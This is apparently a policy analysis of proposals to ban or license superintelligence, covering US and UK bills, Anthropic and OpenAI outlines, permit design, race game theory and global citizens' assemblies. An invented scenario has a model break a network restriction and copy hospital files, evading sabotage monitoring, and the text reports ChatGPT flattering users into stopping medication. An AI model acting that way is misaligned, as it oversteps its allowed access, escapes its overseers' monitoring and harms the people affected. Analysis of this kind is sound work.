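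The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and oblige the country to lead the push for an international ban, according to Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that promotes the bill. More than 70 parliamentarians soon asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it.

The American bill is more detailed. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in "advanced AI development" until a new federal department has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company that broke the rules could face what the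 sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of several leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November suggests five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work in a laboratory with an employee's access), a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safeguards. Under the last, the authorities could block a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*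 (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but argues for limits on how far AI surpasses people. According to Anews, the first proposed capability threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

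| | Statement on Superintelligence | Sanders-Casar bill | Sobel's bill, as Miotti describes it | Amodei's outline | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence (ban); advanced AI (pause, then permits) | Developing superintelligence | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Crossing a capability threshold |
| Authorising body | Not named | Congress for the ban, a new department for permits | Parliament | Government, with tests by agencies or licensed outsiders | Developers, under shared standards |
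| Evidence | Scientific consensus on safety and control | Development plans and model reviews, under rules still to be written | None mentioned | Risk assessment and mandatory tests | Adequate safeguards, starting with monitoring |
| Default | Prohibition stays | Ban stays; pause lasts until rules exist | Ban stays | Model apparently goes ahead unless government blocks it | Each developer decides |
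| Revocation | Not addressed | Department monitors models and oversees removal of dangerous capabilities | None mentioned | Government can block further use | Not addressed |
| Sanction | None | Dissolution; up to 20 years in prison | None mentioned | Blocking; companies stay liable for harm | None |
| Public's role | "Strong public buy-in" | Through Congress | Through Parliament | Through elected government; learns of serious incidents | "Society" decides, by no stated procedure |

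The Sanders-Casar bill may leave a gap between when a company files its plans and when it needs approval for public deployment. In that gap, a laboratory could use a finished model internally unless the department's rules prevented it. Amodei's outline explicitly covers internal use. But according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that lists his principles, the government "may block" a model after a defined administrative process. Under that wording, a model would proceed if the government did nothing.

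The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill and the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, do not mention the threshold of 10^25 training operations that is sometimes linked to the bill, so that link needs confirmation. The figure appears in the EU's AI Act and in a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

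### Where the public comes in

Only the Statement makes the public's agreement a condition of going ahead, but it doesn't specify how to measure "strong public buy-in". A two-thirds majority in a referendum would presumably count. A laboratory might instead point to one favourable poll, or to its billion users. The 2015 summit on gene editing also left "broad societal consensus" undefined. Surveys of researchers could measure scientific consensus, but somebody would have to decide whether laboratory employees count as researchers and how many dissenters are too many.

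Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress would impose the ban and could later repeal it. After that, the department would decide about particular models, with advice from a board of experts. The summary includes no assembly, hearing or vote for citizens. This would still be democratic control, because elected representatives would bind the developers, but voters would have no further say in whether a powerful new model was safe enough for them.

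Amodei would also give the government power over laboratories, but he leaves the decision about whether to build AI with Anthropic. He believes that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". Altman is willing to let society decide the larger question of how much smarter than people AI may become, but he calls his proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit, and doesn't say how society would decide.

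### Would a ban on superintelligence also ban AGI?

The Sanders-Casar summary defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. This definition probably covers AGI. It might also cover some existing models, since a chatbot can already match an ordinary person at translation, programming, summarising documents and many other tasks.

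The press release of 23 September defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". MeriTalk's report of the first announcement, on 3 September, quotes the broader wording, so the sponsors may have narrowed it since. Under the narrower definition, the ban would not cover an AI that only equalled people. The release also doesn't specify which people the AI has to outperform. A model that outperforms the average adult in 90 out of 100 domains, but the leading expert in only 20, would be superintelligent only if the comparison is with the average adult.

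Even the narrower wording is close to OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On that reading, the bill would outlaw what OpenAI has long said it is trying to build. The bill's sponsors might be happy with that, but a voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realise that it could also cover AGI.

The bill also bans what Roll Call calls "precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar explained that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, a more specific aim. But read literally, a ban on deceiving humans could cover a model that bluffs at poker.

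Vague terms are common in regulation, and agencies spend years working out what they mean. They cause more trouble in a law that can send someone to prison for 20 years, because American courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people can't understand. A permit law can avoid much of this problem by punishing an act that is easier to define, such as starting a large training run without a permit. The regulator can then judge how capable the model is without a prison sentence depending on the answer.

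### What a waiting period can do

Amodei's outline would keep a new frontier model from helping to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. How much it would slow AI depends on how quickly models can build their successors. Let w be the waiting period in days, and b the number of days that a model then needs to help produce the next one. A chain of models, each helping to build its successor, can have at most

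365 / (w + b)

generations a year. If b is 90 days, a laboratory gets through about four generations a year without a wait, three and a half with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted, and two with a 90-day wait. If AI reduced b to 10 days, there would be 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with the shorter one and fewer than four with the longer one. The wait therefore makes little difference while people do most of the work, and a great deal if AI takes over.

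The wait doesn't limit how much each generation of models improves, though, and a laboratory could keep using older models in the meantime. It also ends automatically unless an agency extends it. The drug law of 1938 worked similarly, and an understaffed agency could run out of time under it. To require prior authorisation instead, Congress would have to bar laboratories from using the new model for AI research until the agency approved it.

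A laboratory can do useful work while it waits for permission. Anthropic staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems while it delayed its next training run, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to the same report.

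### One training run, step by step

No country has a permit law like the one in this example, and the laboratory, Larch, is invented.

In 2028, a legislature requires laboratories to get separate permits to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations, to use the resulting model inside the company, and to release it. The law also sets limits on risk, such as requiring a laboratory's monitoring to catch at least 99% of a model's attempts at sabotage. Before the law takes effect, an assembly of 150 people chosen by lottery spends four months reviewing these limits. It accepts them but votes 97 to 53 that no new model should work on AI research for its first 180 days, twice as long as the legislature had planned. The legislature must vote publicly on this recommendation, and it approves it.

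Larch applies in March 2029 to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It submits a forecast of what the model will be able to do, a plan to protect the weights, and tests in which its current model attempts sabotage on instruction. The regulator wants to be 95% confident that the monitoring misses no more than 1% of attempts. This takes about 300 attempts without a single miss, because a monitor that missed 1% would get through all 300 with a probability of

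0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

Larch would need to stage about 3 million sabotage attempts to show in the same way that the monitoring misses fewer than one in a million. The calculation is also valid only if real sabotage resembles the staged kind, and a more capable model might find a method nobody thought to test.

The regulator has 120 days to decide, but it is still questioning Larch about security when the deadline passes. Under this law Larch must keep waiting, because a missed deadline doesn't count as approval, but it can ask a court to order a decision. That right matters because officials rarely get blamed when a useful model isn't built, so they have a reason to delay. In August, the regulator permits training but requires a halt halfway through for more tests.

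Larch finishes its model in January 2030 and gets a permit to use it internally. In April, while doing ordinary programming, the model gets past a network restriction and copies files from a hospital's server. The law automatically suspends the permit as soon as anyone at Larch finds out. Staff have to switch the model off, preserve its records, and tell the regulator and the hospital within 24 hours. They go back to their previous model, which still has its permit. A month later, the regulator publishes its findings and revokes the new model's permit, because the model used a method that the staged attempts hadn't covered. Larch can reapply when it has better evidence.

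Automatic suspension gives Larch a strong reason to keep quiet about an incident. In Australia, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before reporting it, even though it had no permit to lose. The penalty for hiding an incident would therefore have to be much harsher than a suspension, and embedded evaluators would make incidents harder to hide. Aviation also uses leniency to encourage reporting, and American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations through the Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty.

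Larch took five months to obtain the first permit. If every laboratory in the country needs one, Larch doesn't lose ground to its domestic rivals, though foreign rivals might gain on it.

### Withdrawing permission after release

Larch's staff could see that the model had broken into a server, but some harms become visible only when many people report what happened to them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that research on democratic AI has concentrated on how the public might shape a system during development and has largely ignored what the public can do after release. They take their standard from the consent of the governed, which requires that citizens remain able to object to what their government is doing, influence what it does next and withdraw their consent.

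The paper proposes a reporting system rather than permits. Anyone who believes an AI system has harmed them can submit a report. An administrator looks for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. Its model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and a later analysis of the reports suggested that the added risk was limited to younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from analyzing those complaints together.

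A regulator could tie permits to such reports. It might announce in advance that it will review a chatbot's permit if reports of the chatbot telling people to stop taking their medication exceed a set rate. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and the chatbot encouraged some users to stop taking medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI reversed the update after about a week, though it was free not to. Dai and colleagues warn that a company that runs its own reporting system can ignore the results, which is a good reason to have a public body run it.

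Public reports would miss some of the worst dangers. The public can't complain about a model that only a laboratory's staff use, and a disaster that happens once leaves no pattern. Withdrawing permission works only if someone can still withdraw the model. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). But nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so a permit to publish them should require much stronger evidence of safety than a permit to sell access.

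### Limits that go out of date

A limit on training operations weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability halves every h months. After t months, a model that once took C operations takes only

C × 2^(−t/h).

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3.5 × 10^24 in a year and 1.25 × 10^24 in two. It would be just as capable, but a law with a limit of 10^25 operations would no longer cover it.

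Under Anthropic's June framework, the threshold would be reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with a measure of capability. By the calculation above, computing needs could fall almost threefold between two annual reviews. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically every month and let the regulator raise it if too many harmless models exceeded it.

The framework would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This spares small companies, but a start-up with no income and a $900 million research budget could train a very large model without being covered.

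OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity. If a model gives the correct pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction. The measure is precise, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it misses some kinds of progress.

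In addition to using measurements, a law could require a permit whenever a laboratory wants to use a new model to improve other models. That trigger depends on what the laboratory does with the model, so more efficient training wouldn't weaken it.

### Can the public trust the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects the largest laboratories, with their many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Exempting small developers would reduce that danger but would also create the gap just described.

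Amodei's comparison supports Le Pogam's worry about officials. In his June essay, he held up the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers, as a model for AI. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already acted, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The power to revoke permission eventually worked, but only after two crashes had exposed what the approval process had missed, and a regulator might not get a second chance with AGI.

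Anthropic's framework would have each developer hire at least one independent evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a laboratory's fees has a reason to please it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks that sold risky mortgage investments and gave those investments top ratings. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the evaluators and collecting the fees from the laboratories. It could also publish its reasons for every permit and let outsiders challenge approvals in court, since developers will challenge refusals.

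Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think that judging models case by case will fail even if the officials are honest. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model may be, so companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams). If they are right, a regulator that follows the rules of prior authorisation should refuse permission, because the developer hasn't shown that its model is safe. But an agency that refused every application for years would face heavy pressure from companies and investors. The legislature could help it resist by setting the minimum evidence in law, so that officials couldn't waive it.

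### A state monopoly on powerful AI

A government that can forbid everyone else to build powerful AI may be tempted to build it itself. The Sanders-Casar summary says that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, but it doesn't say whether this includes the armed forces. American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a law excludes the government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). The word "entity" might cover the government, but a ban meant to bind the Pentagon should say so explicitly.

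Permits would also give politicians power over the companies. A president could delay the application of a laboratory whose chief executive had criticised him and speed up a campaign donor's. The government gave no public reasons when it cut off access to Fable 5 in June. A permit law could require the government to give reasons, protect the head of the agency from political dismissal and let courts overturn decisions made in bad faith. These protections are imperfect, and the Supreme Court has been giving presidents more control over agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

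Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that no existing institution could house an AGI "without inviting immediate attack". Other countries would see the AGI as a threat to everyone if its owners could not control it, and as a threat to the owners' adversaries if they could. This may exaggerate how quickly governments would use force, but the reasoning applies to a state laboratory as much as to a private one, so nationalising AGI would not make it safe.

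A permit law creates a state monopoly only if the government exempts itself. The same rules could apply to a government laboratory. A separate agency could decide on its applications, and members of the legislature could be allowed to see the secret parts. A military project might still break the law in secret. Its engineers would be the most likely to know, so the law would have to protect them if they told the legislature.

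## Whose consent counts when AGI affects every country?

If every American voted yes in a referendum on building AGI, about 4% of the world's people would have agreed to it. The other 96% would face the same risk without having had a vote.

If a country votes against building AGI, somebody else may build it anyway. The European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so a European ban would leave nearly all of that capacity unaffected. Companies could also move their work to countries with looser rules. Ovadya and colleagues call this "jurisdictional arbitrage" and list it among the difficulties in deciding who should steer AI.

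An American refusal would do much more, since the United States has about 75% of the capacity and China about 15%, and companies couldn't quickly rebuild that many data centres abroad. But even this refusal would affect people who had no say in it, such as a patient in Kenya who hoped AGI would find a cure. Opponents would also argue that it let China win. Whether they are right depends on what China would do if the United States stopped, and a simple game helps to compare the possibilities.

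### Two versions of the race

In this hypothetical, the United States and China each choose either to hold back from building more powerful AI or to race ahead. The numbers below rate each outcome for the United States, with higher numbers being better. China's ratings are the same with the roles swapped.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a stag hunt | 2 |

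In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 4 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 4 if they had held back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a hare, the stag escapes. In this version, racing alone is worth only 3, so the United States would rather hold back if China does too. It races only if it expects China to race.

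How much trust does that take? Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is the better choice if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

Two countries that would both prefer to hold back will therefore race if each is only 60% sure the other will hold back. The required confidence rises with the number of players. If six laboratories had to hold back and a single defector could ruin the effort, each would need to be about 92% sure of each of its five rivals, since 0.922^5 ≈ 2/3.

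Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first digital minister, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the AI race is a stag hunt. They describe a race between laboratories inside a larger race between Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by saying that China would win, so ending the race between the two countries would remove the best excuse for the race between laboratories. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance that the others are keeping their word, and that AI does not have to be placed under a single world power.

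People inside the laboratories have made statements consistent with this view. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) recounts that in late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI improves itself. Founders and chief scientists also signed, in a personal capacity. By late September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures.

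Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits and "global coordination" between countries. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes his admission that the risks require "even more prudence" than Anthropic had shown. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, the only part of the plan that a company could carry out alone, and Sam Altman made the same promise within hours.

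The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a conference in October that he often asks the heads of large AI companies why they don't slow down. World Journal's *遠見高峰會／學者哈拉瑞：AI競賽已近瘋狂 無人放慢腳步* (2026) reports that they nearly always answer that they can't trust their competitors. When he then asks whether they can trust the superintelligence they are building, they say they can.

These statements are weak evidence, though, because an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same. He would also want his rivals to stop, and would blame them for his own speed. OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). A company that would slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same could adopt that policy, but so could a company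 that would race regardless. We would learn more if the companies were offered a slowdown they could verify and had to accept or refuse it.

### Does being ahead make racing the best choice?

President Trump doesn't seem to see AI development as a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters he would rather not work closely with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If the United States is sure to win, and winning is worth more than a shared slowdown, it should race whatever China does, even if better verification could show that China was slowing down.

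Whether winning is worth more than a shared slowdown depends on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a safe American victory is worth 5, a shared slowdown 4, and a catastrophe 0. If racing adds a chance d of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 5(1 − d), which falls below 4 once d exceeds 20%. At a 10% risk, racing alone is worth 4.5 and is still the better choice.

This calculation treats human extinction as no worse than losing to China, which also scored 0. If a catastrophe scores −10, racing alone is worth

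5(1 − d) − 10d = 5 − 15d,

and a risk of about 7% is enough to make a shared slowdown better. So two presidents who agree that the extra risk is 10% could be playing different games, because one thinks extinction is much worse than Chinese supremacy and the other doesn't. A president who thinks the risk is negligible will race in either case. Landemore and Tang may be right about how governments ought to see the race, but that doesn't mean the governments see it that way.

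The American lead is also in doubt. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, found Chinese officials confident that they were ahead because their technology was cheaper, according to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026). Both countries can race because each believes it has a decisive lead, even though at most one of them does. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models. If it is, China soon shares some of what American laboratories gain by racing.

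A lead also doesn't have to be a reason to race, because a country that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still be in front. In the stag hunt table, this would raise the United States' payoff for holding back while China races. If that payoff rose from 0 to, say, 1.5, the United States would need to be only one-third sure that China would hold back too. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 treats a lead this way, since the company says it wouldn't pause without a significant one.

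Holding back on AGI also means giving up less if other AI development can continue. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let safe uses such as translation speed up, and give them the computing power that would otherwise go to systems nobody understands.

If the payoff from racing alone really is 5, assurance won't be enough and somebody will have to penalize racing. A penalty greater than 1 would turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The Montreal Protocol, which Tang cites as a model, used both assurance and penalties. Governments could see each other's timetables for giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, and they restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join.

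### Could an assembly be the witness?

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification and a witness every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit don't meet the second condition, because the laboratories engage them and set the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments.

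An assembly like that would have no stake in either side's victory, but its members couldn't tell whether a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia was secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to find that out by examining chips, power use and company records, which fits Xiyue's advice to leave technical diagnosis to specialists. The assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, question the inspectors in public and announce who had broken the agreement.

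Governments might still not believe a citizens' assembly. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's bases. An AI treaty would probably need inspectors from each side too, and an assembly would mostly add legitimacy for everyone else.

Verification also has to lead to action when it finds a problem. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside laboratories. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, warns that such testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*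 (2026). In a stag hunt between two governments, a credible report of cheating may be enough, because the other side can start racing again. That threat protects the government that makes it, but not people in other countries.

### A global consultation in three stages

In August 2026, Landemore published a plan for consulting the world's eight billion people. She would prefer in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but she fears there isn't time. Her plan therefore starts with a faster method and adds slower stages while the world waits.

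Companies that run AI platforms would first ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Google's Gemini alone has more than 900 million monthly users. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months and identify where regions disagreed, for instance if Europeans cared more about individual privacy and Indians more about national control of data.

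People from different countries would then discuss the draft together online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. Finally, countries would hold national and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly, which could ratify, change or replace the earlier texts. If time ran out before then, the first draft would still be available.

Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy because users may not represent humanity. But she argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations kept the documents and corrected the exclusion. She also worries that AI models compress the world's moral diversity and that nobody could see how they had turned millions of answers into one text. If several models debated, there would be a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few laboratories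 would still control the models.

Her comparison with early constitutions works only if there is time to correct the first draft. Women could win the vote later because the countries that had excluded them still existed. If a laboratory used the first draft to justify building AGI, the people left out might never be included.

The first stage also misses the approximately 2.2 billion people who are offline (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*) and people in mainland China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Even a huge number of answers wouldn't fix this. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win 46 of the 48 states, would lose.

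The plan may also fail to settle whether AGI should be built. Landemore wants the first draft to be minimal and broadly endorsed, so the models might leave out anything that divides people, as the scoring in Anthropic's 2023 experiment did. A draft could require that AI never escape human control without addressing whether anyone may build AGI. The organisers could avoid this by asking that question separately and publishing the answer even if people were split.

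The finished constitution wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. But the UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and its two main human rights treaties took effect only in 1976. Landemore expects countries that stay out of the constitution to face consequences sooner, by losing access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals. Those losses might matter to a country with few chips, but they would put little pressure on the United States, which has three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity.

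### Starting from communities

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began before Landemore published her plan, relies less on the companies than her plan does. It wants communities to hold their own assemblies on AI and the UN to make global citizen deliberation part of its work. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups from Senegal, India, Uganda and Chile. Connected by Data, a British nonprofit, runs it for now.

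The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, when governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, and later that month sent them recommendations for their next meeting. In September, it held workshops in San Francisco, in Washington and online to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Local groups can use such a toolkit without waiting for a treaty or a laboratory's help. But the assemblies' results will only be public input until the UN agrees to use them.

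Organisers can connect local meetings in different ways. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) described five templates, including a network of local dialogues that follow a common framework and feed a global report. Another is to pay for existing assemblies to take up AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate change might consider data centres' electricity use. This would be cheap, but whoever commissioned the discussions would choose the subjects.

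A global assembly chosen by lottery would let people in different countries argue with each other. Organisers tried this in 2021, before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local organisations then found candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members, who met online with interpreters.

If a 100-member global assembly on AGI allocated seats by population, each member would represent about 80 million people. India and China would have about 18 seats each and the United States about four. This is fair if every person counts equally, but an American president would be unlikely to obey an assembly in which the United States had so few seats.

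In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) want a permanent body of this kind to take up AI. When they wrote, organisers were setting one up with climate as its first subject. Patel and Wilson hope it could educate and involve millions of people, which would partly answer the complaint that 100 strangers can't speak for everyone else. A lottery reaches far fewer people than Landemore's first stage, but it can include someone who has never used a chatbot.

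### What governments have agreed on

The UN has created two bodies that could receive a global assembly's recommendations. One is a scientific panel of 40 researchers, set up by a resolution of all 193 member states, which published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva the following week. The panel gathers evidence, and the Dialogue is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

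Neither body can stop a training run. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that getting 193 countries to agree was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. The UN also launched a commission there with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, all companies that would profit from AGI. It had no members from universities or civil society, which includes groups that work with the people AGI might harm. Critics objected in an open letter.

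Many governments aren't equipped to give informed consent either. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write that AI is reaching much of Asia faster than regulators can learn to evaluate it. They want the UN to help train officials, judges and auditors, and to give outside groups a formal way to submit evidence. Without such help, a government that approved AGI would largely be relying on the developers' account of what it was approving.

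In September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for mandatory independent tests of frontier models before deployment, international incident reporting, and possibly an institution to verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed certain thresholds. More than 20 leaders endorsed the call, but The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that the United States, China and India didn't sign. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, so the signatories can control at most about a tenth of it.

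The two absent powers have different objections. Trump told the UN that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China's ambassador told the Security Council he wanted a consensus-based global framework "at an early date", according to The Irish Times. China risks little by supporting a framework that needs everyone's consent, since it would then have a veto. Its position still leaves more room for negotiation than Washington's.

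The two governments did agree in September to alert each other to dangerous AI incidents, and they planned a dialogue for November. They had also agreed in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. These steps are useful, but neither government can learn from incident alerts whether the other is holding back, which a player in a stag hunt needs to know.

Agreements on technology can also take a long time. The UN first convened experts in 2004 to discuss how states behave in cyberspace, and they produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The permanent UN body that now deals with the subject still can't make binding rules.

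Even a vote of all countries would be a poor measure of the world's consent. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu has as many votes as India, and the 97 smallest members are a majority even though they have less than a tenth of the world's people. If every person had one vote instead, India and China together would have more than a third of the votes. Switzerland, which has a smaller version of this problem, changes its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. A similar rule for AGI would protect both small countries and large populations, but it would make approval much harder to obtain.

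### People whose governments don't ask them

Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, and nearly 40% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic. When an autocratic government signs a treaty, international law treats the whole country as bound. But people who can't safely refuse haven't consented, even if their ruler has signed.

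Leaving them out would be worse, because they would face the risk without even weak representation. Organisers could invite them to a global assembly by lottery, let them vote secretly and avoid publishing results by country. But the organisers couldn't be sure that a member in Beijing felt free to speak, or that the authorities hadn't chosen the candidates. The answers might also surprise Western campaigners, since Chinese respondents in the 2024 Ipsos survey were about twice as likely as Americans to see more benefits than drawbacks in products that use AI. Some of them may have been cautious with the pollster, but it would be a mistake to assume that they secretly share American worries.

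Washington and Beijing would also need a much stronger mandate to build AGI together than to agree not to build it for ten years, because governments that refrain from exposing their citizens to a risk of extinction don't have to claim that those citizens accepted it. This favours restraint while there is no good way to ask everyone. It doesn't settle the matter, because a ten-year pause would have victims too, as Bostrom's argument shows.

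### People who can't be asked yet

About 30% of people alive today are under 18. They can't vote in most countries, although they would live with AGI the longest. Parents usually decide for young children, and could do so indirectly by voting in a referendum. An assembly could also include teenagers.

Nobody can ask people who haven't been born whether they consent to AGI, and it is hard even to say what they would be entitled to complain about. AGI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so building it would change who is born. A person born in 2100 in a poor and unfree world that AGI had created couldn't say that it had made her worse off, because she wouldn't exist without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think it would be wrong to create that world knowingly, which suggests that we can wrong future people without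 making any particular one of them worse off.

Some governments appoint somebody to speak for future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and criticise their decisions but can't veto them. In 2015, researchers in Yahaba, a small Japanese town, asked some residents to plan the town's future as if they were living there in 2060. These residents were more willing to make sacrifices for the long term than those who spoke for the present. An assembly on AGI could give some of its members the same task.

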